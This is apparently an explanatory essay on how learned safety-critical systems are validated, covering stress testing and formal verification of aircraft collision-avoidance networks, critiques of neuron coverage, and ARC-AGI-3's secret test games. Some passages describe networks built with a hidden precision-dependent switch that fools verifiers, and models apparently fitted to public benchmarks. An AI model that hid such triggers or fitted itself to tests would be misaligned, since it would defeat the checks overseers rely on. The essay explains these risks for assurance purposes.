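Falsification alone has limited value here because a pilot who swerves into another aircraft at the last second can defeat any warning system. The FAA's *AC 90-120* tells flight crews that ACAS alone does not ensure safe separation in every case. Designers therefore also need the second task, which identifies plausible failures, and the third, which estimates how often they would happen.

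### How adaptive stress testing works

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, then on the team validating ACAS X, developed a method for the second task in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The method trains a program to act as the system's opponent.

1. **Simulator.** Two simulated aircraft, both equipped with ACAS X, fly towards each other second by second. The sensors are free of noise, and the pilots obey a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.
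2. **Disturbances.** The opponent controls how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. It can make them climb, descend, turn or change speed.
3. **Likelihood.** A statistical model built from radar records of US airspace gives the likelihood of each manoeuvre.
4. **Reward.** The opponent receives the logarithm of the likelihood at each step. At the end it receives a bonus for a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if there was none.
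5. **Search.** The opponent tries thousands of flights and returns more often to the opening moves that have earned the most, while still trying neglected ones. This procedure is known as Monte Carlo tree search.

The penalty steers the search towards collisions, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000. Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so more plausible flights score higher. Two manoeuvres with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.2 together score −3.2, while likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.01 score −5.3. The opponent therefore scores higher with two slightly unusual manoeuvres than with an ordinary one followed by a bizarre one.

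The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state Lee and colleagues could not read or reset. To work around this, they let the opponent choose the starting numbers of the simulator's random-number generator. The same numbers always produce the same flight, so the opponent could return to any moment by replaying the flight from the beginning.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18. They had chosen starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then let an opponent control the pilots, so this is not a failure rate of 18%. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

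In one of the 18, ACAS X issued a command to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted. The pilot then climbed from below towards the other aircraft. In others, pilots first did the opposite of the ACAS X command, or suddenly dived towards an aircraft they were about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues judged such behaviour to be extremely rare.

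With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Engineers could address the cause of some of these. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and followed identical instructions, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affects TCAS, and were working on it.

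For the comparison with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the opponent when one system failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best flights from each.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a near-collision | 28 of 27,000 | 39 of 27,000 |
| Encounters that produced them | 10 of 2,700 | 22 of 2,700 |

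The second row is the fairer comparison, because flights from the same starting position can be nearly identical. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 about 5% of the time. The result also depends on how well the opponent learned to attack each system, so it is more useful as a list of weaknesses than as a measure of safety. For instance, ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it waits longer, and the search showed that this can leave too little time when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

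Better evidence of overall safety comes from large random simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop ACAS X. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results for three sets of encounters:

| Set | Simulated encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
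| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X did better on every set and roughly halved the number of alerts in a separate test. But the benefit ranges from 17% to 54% depending on the set, so anyone quoting a single figure would need to name the set. The average also doesn't show individual encounters, such as the 28 flights in the first table, in which the new system causes a near-collision that the old one would have prevented.

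### Counting rare failures with importance sampling

Random simulation needs many runs when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the oversampling.

Suppose that the other pilot makes a sudden climb in one encounter out of 10,000, and that a tester makes it happen in half of the simulations. Out of 1,000 simulations, about 500 include a sudden climb, and 100 of those end in a near-collision. None of the other 500 do. Sudden climbs are 5,000 times as common in the simulator as in reality, so each near-collision counts for only 1/5,000:

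P(fail) ≈ (100 × 1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

At that rate, ordinary random simulation would need about 5 million encounters to produce 100 near-collisions, while the tester found a similar number of near-collisions in 1,000 encounters.

The estimate depends on knowing how often sudden climbs happen. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the failure probability is ten times higher, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

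A less obvious weakness is that only 500 simulations had no sudden climb. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure show that the failure rate in such encounters is below about 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000. These encounters make up 99.99% of real traffic, so the tester has not ruled out a total failure rate 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling precisely estimates the risk from the danger the tester thought of, but it can leave very few simulations for finding others.

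### A property that a computer can prove

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those that no tester has tried. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied this approach to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. One of their properties is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never answers "clear of conflict". To make it precise, they had to put a number on every term:

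If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(int) ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Here ρ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet, θ is its direction in radians, and ψ is its heading relative to one's own (not the safety property above). The last two inputs are the speeds of one's own aircraft and the other aircraft in feet per second. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees. Since the lowest score is best, the conclusion means that some turn always scores better than "clear of conflict".

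The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. This makes proof possible, because fixing which neurons are on and which are off reduces the whole network to a linear formula.

A network with one input and two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let x be any number from 0 to 2, and let the network compute:

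a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 2x − 2)

y = a − b

The claim is that y never exceeds 1. Since x is never negative, neuron a is always on and a = x. Neuron b can be on or off, which leaves two cases.

- If x ≤ 1, neuron b is off. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, neuron b is on. Then y = x − (2x − 2) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover all the infinitely many values of x, so the claim is proved. Suppose instead that the claim were that y never exceeds 0.9. A tester who tried x = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would get 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and see no problem. The case analysis shows that this claim is false, because y = 1 when x = 1.

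### Reluplex and the verifiers that followed

A network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, using the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. At first it allows a neuron's output to differ from what its input should produce, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five corrections to that neuron have failed. It also calculates bounds on each neuron's value, which often show that the neuron can only be on, like neuron a in the example. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

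If the search finds a violation, the property is false and the user has a counterexample. If the search exhausts every case, the property is proved. Earlier programs had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. These are some of the results from 2017:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
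| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

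The counterexample in the last row was an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. The fault therefore came from compressing the table into a network, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

Verifiers have since become faster and more varied. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the main approaches. Many programs now calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. This is quick, but the ranges may be too wide to show whether the property holds. If so, the program divides the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. Much or all of this work can run on graphics processors. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type often used for images.

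Large networks remain hard to verify, because the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification still faces severe problems of scale and specification with large general-purpose models. The specification problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for which combinations of a million pixels show a pedestrian.

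### When the running program differs from the proved one

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision, a common format, because there is no room for the extra 1. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and a processor that performs many additions in parallel may not always do them in the same order.

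Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can break a guarantee. They used networks that classify small images and a verifier meant to prove that no slight change to an image would alter the answer. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just give its guarantee, then made tiny random changes to the pixels. They found altered images within the guaranteed range that the running program classified differently.

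Szász and colleagues went further and built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the precision of the arithmetic or the order of operations. Such a network behaves well in theory but gives wrong answers for most inputs on a particular kind of computer. These networks misled every verifier the team tested.

How serious this is depends on who supplied the network. If the supplier is honest, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. Requiring the right instruction to win by more than the largest possible rounding error would solve the problem. An untrusted supplier, however, could have designed the network to magnify a rounding error, so a regulator would need to verify the program as it runs on the aircraft's own hardware.

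Reluplex has a similar limitation because it uses floating-point arithmetic for its own calculations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it became too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. That caveat applies to every result described as "proved" in the table above.

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found only a few papers that took floating-point arithmetic into account. More recent work, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), addresses it directly. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed a simpler solution for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. They round the sensor readings to a fixed grid before the network receives them. The number of possible inputs is then finite,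 and a computer can run the network on every one. This check accounts for rounding errors because it runs the program itself, provided that the aircraft uses the same software and hardware.

### From a single answer to a whole flight

A proof about one of the network's answers may have little to do with avoiding a collision. In the property above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined speed of at least 980 + 960 = 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. The strongest turn available is 3 degrees per second, so the network's advice comes far too late. The property is a sensible check for gross errors, but an aircraft whose network satisfies it could still collide.

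To prove that a flight is safe, researchers have to model both how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, modelled both for the full range of speeds and directions the networks were designed for. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the network's advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

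They worked backwards from near-collisions, dividing all the possible ones into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier if the network had given the instruction that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or they reached a starting point outside the system's range of about 18 kilometres. Reaching such a starting point meant they had found a path from a safe start to a near-collision. They rounded positions to a grid to keep the number of them finite, then replayed each suspicious path on the original networks without rounding.

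The method usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, an intruder approached from behind while the other aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the network ordered a turn that brought the aircraft back into the intruder's way. The system causes this kind of collision, and a low average collision rate would not reveal it. Bak and Tran did not run the same test on the table, so the result does not show whether it has the same fault.

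They did prove that, under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs never has a near-collision if the aircraft flies within a narrower range of speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, these speeds are faster than an airliner's normal cruise, and at 964 feet per second the original networks failed again.

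Bak and Tran also measured how often random simulation would find failures. For each of two kinds of encounter, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. Batches averaged 17 failures when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when they were converging vertically. At the lower rate, about 93% of batches would contain no failures.

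So a tester who ran one batch of the second kind would probably have seen no near-collisions in 1.5 million simulations, even though the system can have them. Using the rule of three, the tester could correctly put the failure rate below 2 in a million for encounters drawn in the same way, but could not conclude that no failure exists. A guided search cannot establish that either, and it gives no upper limit on the rate. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where their opponent found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

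### What an outsider can check

A failure is the easiest result to check, because an outsider can confirm it with one replay, without having to trust the person who found it. Checking a claim that a system is safe takes more than one replay.

| Result | What the outsider needs | What the outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | The system and the recorded inputs | That the failure is real |
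| A search that found none | The system, the simulator and the search settings | How thoroughly the testers looked |
| An estimated failure rate | The same, plus the assumed likelihood of each disturbance | Whether the rate follows from the assumptions |
| A proved property | The network, the formula and the verifier | Whether the property holds for the idealised network |
| A proof about whole flights | The same, plus the model of how the aircraft move | Whether collisions are impossible under the stated assumptions |

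Katz, Barrett and colleagues put their program and experiments online, and Bak and Tran published their code with instructions for reproducing every result, so outsiders can repeat the proofs and replay the counterexamples. Lee and colleagues describe their method in enough detail for others to rebuild it, but repeating their comparison exactly would require the compiled programs they received from the FAA.

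The design of ACAS X is nevertheless fairly open. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that the ACAS X standard includes the cost tables and a working implementation, whereas TCAS came with only an informal outline of its program. Anyone with the ACAS X standard can build a version and attack it using their own search.

Outsiders who check a proof should also ask which properties failed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring option when the intruder was distant and much slower. They expected it could not, but found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks. They decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. They may be right, and readers can judge because the paper reports the failed property. A manufacturer that published only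 its successful proofs would hide both the failure and the decision to accept it.

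## Neuron coverage: a visible measure tested against real faults

When a network is too large for a proof, its developers have to rely on tests, and outsiders will want to know how much those tests covered. In 2017, researchers proposed measuring this with a percentage called neuron coverage. They published its definition, so anyone with access to the network can calculate it. But openly reporting the percentage is only useful if tests with higher neuron coverage are better tests, and several teams have since found reasons to doubt that they are.

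### Code coverage and a braking rule

Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have run. The simplest version of code coverage is based on lines, and stricter versions are based on decisions. Suppose a programmer writes a rule to brake if there is an obstacle ahead and either the gap is short or the road is wet.

A tester could try one case in which all three conditions are true and another in which all three are false. These two tests run every line and produce both outcomes. But if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the program would still pass both.

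Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, would expose the mistake. Aviation authorities expect it for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Obstacle | Short gap | Wet road | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
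| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in the gap, and tests 3 and 4 only in the road surface. The program with the wrong "and" fails test 1 because it doesn't brake. A rule with n conditions typically needs n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

MC/DC works because the programmer's decisions are in the code. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same lines run whether the picture shows an empty road or a child. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave 15 networks ten random inputs each, and every line of code ran in all 15. A network with random weights would also have reached 100% line coverage.

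### How to calculate neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test:

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for test x, and t is the threshold. The paper's printed formula uses the symbol for "every" test, but the text makes clear that one test is enough.

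Suppose a network has four neurons, and a tester shows it two pictures. The outputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Neuron | Picture A | Picture B | Covered if t = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | No |

Three of the four neurons are covered, so neuron coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.25 it would be 100%, and with a threshold of 0.75 it would be 50%.

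The threshold matters just as much in real networks. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs covered at most 33% of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, and between 2.5% and 3.9% in the three driving networks. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, report that 25 random inputs can cover almost every neuron, and that undiscovered errors remain after coverage reaches 100%. Differences in threshold and network probably explain why similar tests can give coverage of about 3% in one study and nearly 100% in another.

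The argument for neuron coverage is that different neurons respond to different features, so tests that activate more neurons should exercise more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues supported this with a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits. Two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for two pictures of different digits.

### What DeepXplore and DeepTest found in driving networks

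The DeepXplore program takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually alters a picture until one network disagrees with the others. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the picture by hand.

The program started from 2,000 pictures for each of three driving networks and found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per network. In one case, a network correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, into the guardrail, when the program made the picture slightly darker.

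It is less clear whether coverage helped find such errors. In three runs with handwritten digits, the program found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements when it was also set to increase coverage. Pei and colleagues argued that these disagreements were more varied, because the altered pictures were 7% to 30% further from the originals. But distance from the original is a poor measure of variety. A hundred pictures darkened by the same large amount would all be far from their originals but would test much the same thing.

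Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three steering networks that had done well in a competition run by the online school Udacity. They altered road pictures by rotating or blurring them, for example, or by adding artificial rain and fog. Nobody had recorded the correct steering angle for each altered picture, so they assumed that a change such as fog should barely affect it. They counted an error when:

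(human driver's angle − network's angle)² > λ × the network's mean squared error on the original pictures

The tester chooses the tolerance λ. With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors. They would have counted 39,690 with λ = 1 and 3,464 with λ = 10. One network made 4,112 of the 6,339 errors in artificial fog. The researchers checked the λ = 5 results by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms.

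Tian and colleagues also built a search that combined alterations to raise neuron coverage, which rose from 46% to 88% in one network. But this search produced only 820 of the 6,339 errors. The rest came from alterations they had applied without regard to coverage. The guided search probably used far fewer pictures, so it may have been efficient. However, they compared guided and unguided pictures by the coverage reached, not by the errors revealed.

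*DeepXplore* and *DeepTest* therefore show that driving networks make alarming mistakes, but not that neuron coverage helps to find them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the mistakes were more likely found because the tests deliberately searched for errors.

### A test of the measure itself

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improved the tests. They used eight networks, ranging from 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four recognized handwritten digits, two classified small photographs, and two steered a car.

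They started with two standard attacks, which alter a picture slightly so that a network gets it wrong. They added a term to each attack to reward spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 sets of tests with more than 200,000 pictures in total.

They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a good set of tests. For each quality, they had 64 results from different networks, attacks, thresholds and scores. A correlation of at least 0.7 counted as strong.

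| Quality | How they measured it | Strong improvement with coverage | Deterioration with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Share of altered pictures that the network got wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural pictures | Two standard scores for the realism of images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Varied answers | How evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible ones | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

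Many of these correlations were weak, so the results show only that a developer cannot count on coverage to improve tests, not that coverage always makes them worse.

One set of digit tests shows the problem with variety. The researchers started with 30 pictures of each digit that the network read correctly, then altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then answered "8" for 45% of the pictures. Pictures of an 8 normally activate more neurons than pictures of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the pictures look more like an 8.

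The finding about faults needs more caution. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time when coverage had no weight and 35% when it had the greatest weight. Some decline is to be expected, because a search with two goals has less freedom to pursue either. The comparison shows that seeking coverage makes the attacks less successful, but it doesn't show how well coverage would measure tests that people had collected in some other way.

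A more basic objection is that neuron coverage ignores combinations. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A picture with a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so a tester could reach 100% coverage without showing the network a stop sign on an empty road.

They also ran the published DeepXplore and DeepTest programs and found that many of the resulting road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. No driver could steer from a white picture, so a wrong answer there is not a fault. Because both teams had released their programs, other people could find out what was wrong with the measure.

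### Replies and refined measures

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the sole goal of a search, though they do not call it useless. They also point out that code coverage has a similar weakness, since research on ordinary software found no strong correlation between code coverage and how effective tests are.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for keeping coverage separate from fault-finding. A test set made up entirely of trick pictures may reveal many faults and still leave ordinary driving untested. Low coverage would then describe that set correctly.

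This is a good defence of coverage in general, but it helps neuron coverage less. A line of code that no test has run gives the programmer something specific to test next. An inactive neuron rarely does, because many neurons respond to a mixture of things. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention one that reacts to cats, foxes and cars.

Researchers have tried several ways to improve the measure. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focus on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and report that this helps engineers build more robust systems.

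Surprise adequacy measures how far a network's internal response to a test picture lies from its responses to the training pictures. A familiar street should get a low score, and a street under volcanic ash a high one. The score has no upper limit, so testers choose a range and divide it into equal sections. Surprise coverage is the percentage of sections that contain at least one test's score. If the range runs from 0 to 10 in ten sections, tests with scores of 0.4, 0.7, 3.2 and 12 reach two sections, which gives a coverage of 20%. The test that scored 12 is the most unusual, but it doesn't increase the coverage because its score is outside the range.

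A measure from 2023 called Neural Coverage, or NLC, avoids such arbitrary limits by calculating how much the neurons' outputs vary together. However, Kim and colleagues found that adding tests can lower the NLC score. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, which lowers the score.

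NLC handles this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same real test pictures 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

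The evidence that higher coverage leads to better networks is also weak. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided search. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and the search was less effective than an ordinary attack.

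Nearly all of this research uses artificial attacks as faults. But developers also make coding mistakes or choose bad training settings, and networks get ordinary pictures wrong without being attacked. Kim and colleagues write that there is still no comprehensive collection of real faults. As a substitute, they used 101 networks into which a program had inserted typical developer mistakes. The standard test pictures exposed 44 of the 101, and slightly altered versions exposed 46. It is therefore still an open question in 2026 whether any of the refined measures reliably predicts the discovery of real faults.

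### Counting situations instead of neurons

Testers can also count the situations in which they have tried the system. This requires no access to the network, and the gaps are easy to understand. "No test in snow at night" is more helpful to a tester than "neuron 4,107 never exceeded 0.5". Counting situations also works well for tests of whole drives.

Suppose a tester lists five conditions with four values each:

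- **Weather:** clear, rain, fog, snow
- **Light:** day, dusk, lit night, dark night
- **Road:** motorway, main road, city street, country lane
- **Traffic:** none, light, heavy, jam
- **Hazard:** none, pedestrian, cyclist, deer

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Testing each of them may be too expensive, so testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as fog with a cyclist or a jam at dusk. Five conditions form ten pairs of conditions, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 in total. A single test covers ten of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. With a careful choice, 16 are also enough:

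| | Day | Dusk | Lit night | Dark night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Motorway, no traffic, no hazard | Main road, heavy traffic, deer | City street, jam, pedestrian | Country lane, light traffic, cyclist |
| **Rain** | Main road, light traffic, pedestrian | Motorway, jam, cyclist | Country lane, heavy traffic, no hazard | City street, no traffic, deer |
| **Fog** | City street, heavy traffic, cyclist | Country lane, no traffic, pedestrian | Motorway, light traffic, deer | Main road, jam, no hazard |
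| **Snow** | Country lane, jam, deer | City street, light traffic, no hazard | Main road, no traffic, cyclist | Motorway, heavy traffic, pedestrian |

Pairwise tests will reveal a fault that occurs whenever two particular values occur together, such as fog and a cyclist, but may miss one that needs three. The 16 test drives cover 100% of the pairs, 25% of the possible combinations of three values (160 of 640) and 1.6% of the full combinations (16 of 1,024). The tester could truthfully report any of these figures as the coverage.

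All three figures also depend on which conditions are listed. Suppose the camera was clean in every drive, and someone adds the state of the camera as a sixth condition with four values. The tests now cover 180 of 240 pairs, so pairwise coverage drops from 100% to 75%, even though the tests haven't changed and the gap already existed. Similarly, a failure to test a white truck that looks like a cloud would lower the percentage only if someone had listed that condition.

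A program can reduce this dependence on human imagination by extracting the conditions from data. Kim and colleagues describe a method that learns the features in which pictures differ, then checks which combinations the tests cover. They report that its results correlate strongly with finding faults. But a program cannot learn a feature missing from its pictures, so the list will still have gaps.

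A fault may go undetected even in a covered combination. Counting one foggy drive as a test of fog assumes that the car behaves similarly in all fog, but a slight change in brightness changed the decision of the network that hit the guardrail. Simulated conditions also have to resemble real ones. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that image filters like those in DeepTest cannot reproduce complex weather.

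Counting situations and looking inside the network can complement each other. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures tied to a network's structure provide more assurance when used with measures independent of it. But a passenger or regulator can dispute a list of situations without knowing anything about neurons.

### What to publish beside the percentage

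A maker that advertises "100% scenario coverage" for the 16 drives would be telling the truth and giving the reader almost nothing to go on. A more useful statement would be:

> Version 4.2 passed 14 of 16 simulated drives. The drives covered all 160 pairs of values from the five conditions listed below, with one drive per combination tested. The camera was clean throughout. The car failed in fog with a cyclist and in snow with a pedestrian.

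The version number is necessary because the result may not hold after an update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular system configuration and environment. The number of drives matters because a car that succeeds once in each combination can still have a high failure rate in each. The failures must be reported because coverage counts the tests a maker ran, including those the car failed.

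The maker should also publish who drew up the list, which combinations they left out as impossible, and how common each condition is in real traffic. Excluding a cyclist on a motorway may be reasonable, but readers should be able to object. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose storing each scenario as a record that people can review, with its goal, surroundings, other road users and difficulties. Their system is still an early design, but such records would let an outsider rerun a drive instead of trusting a summary.

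The maker of a system should report a neuron coverage figure together with the activation threshold and the layers it counts. Pei and colleagues reported that their program reached 100% in the driving networks within about 12 seconds, but they had left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. The maker should also cite evidence that a higher score on the measure goes with more faults found in systems of the same kind. Without that evidence, the percentage may still help the maker's engineers plan tests, but it gives a buyer no reason to expect fewer failures.

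## ARC-AGI-3: a public method with secret test cases

A maker that knows exactly which 16 drives an assessor will run can tune its car for those drives and neglect the rest. This is the strongest argument for hiding part of a validation, and it doesn't depend on trade secrets. For the same reason, ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI models, has a public method but keeps most of its games secret.

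### How a known test loses its value

Volkswagen showed how strong the temptation can be. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on. Laboratories ran the test on rollers with a published sequence of speeds, so the software could identify it from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, without machine learning.

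Developers can unintentionally fit a learned system to a test by using the test many times. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each of which would recognise 80% of all possible pictures, and tests them all on the same 100 pictures. If the versions make their mistakes independently, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The best of 20 scores is typically almost two standard deviations above the average, so the top version will probably score about 87% on the test, but it would score only about 80% on new pictures.

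A larger test set reduces the problem. With 10,000 pictures, the best version would score only about 80.7%. Hiding the pictures would not help, because the team needed only the scores to pick the best version. Whoever runs a secret test therefore also has to limit how often each developer can take it.

Evidence from real test sets is more reassuring than this example. For years, researchers had compared networks on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing networks on new pictures collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the networks stayed largely the same. If years of reusing the same test set had caused the fall, the newest networks should have lost the most, and they did not. Recht and colleagues concluded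 that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

A heavily used public test may therefore still show which of two networks is better, but it is a weaker guide to how often a network will fail, which regulators and patients need to know.

Fitting a model to a test has also become easier since 2019. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, argues that models were fitted to the foundation's two earlier tests in this way, by accident or design. Google's Gemini 3, for example, referred to colours by the code numbers those tests use, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor the codes. This is good evidence that Gemini had learned from ARC puzzles, but many of those are public, so it does not show that Gemini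 had been trained on the secret ones.

### How the games work

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

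The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the AI's number of actions, then:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

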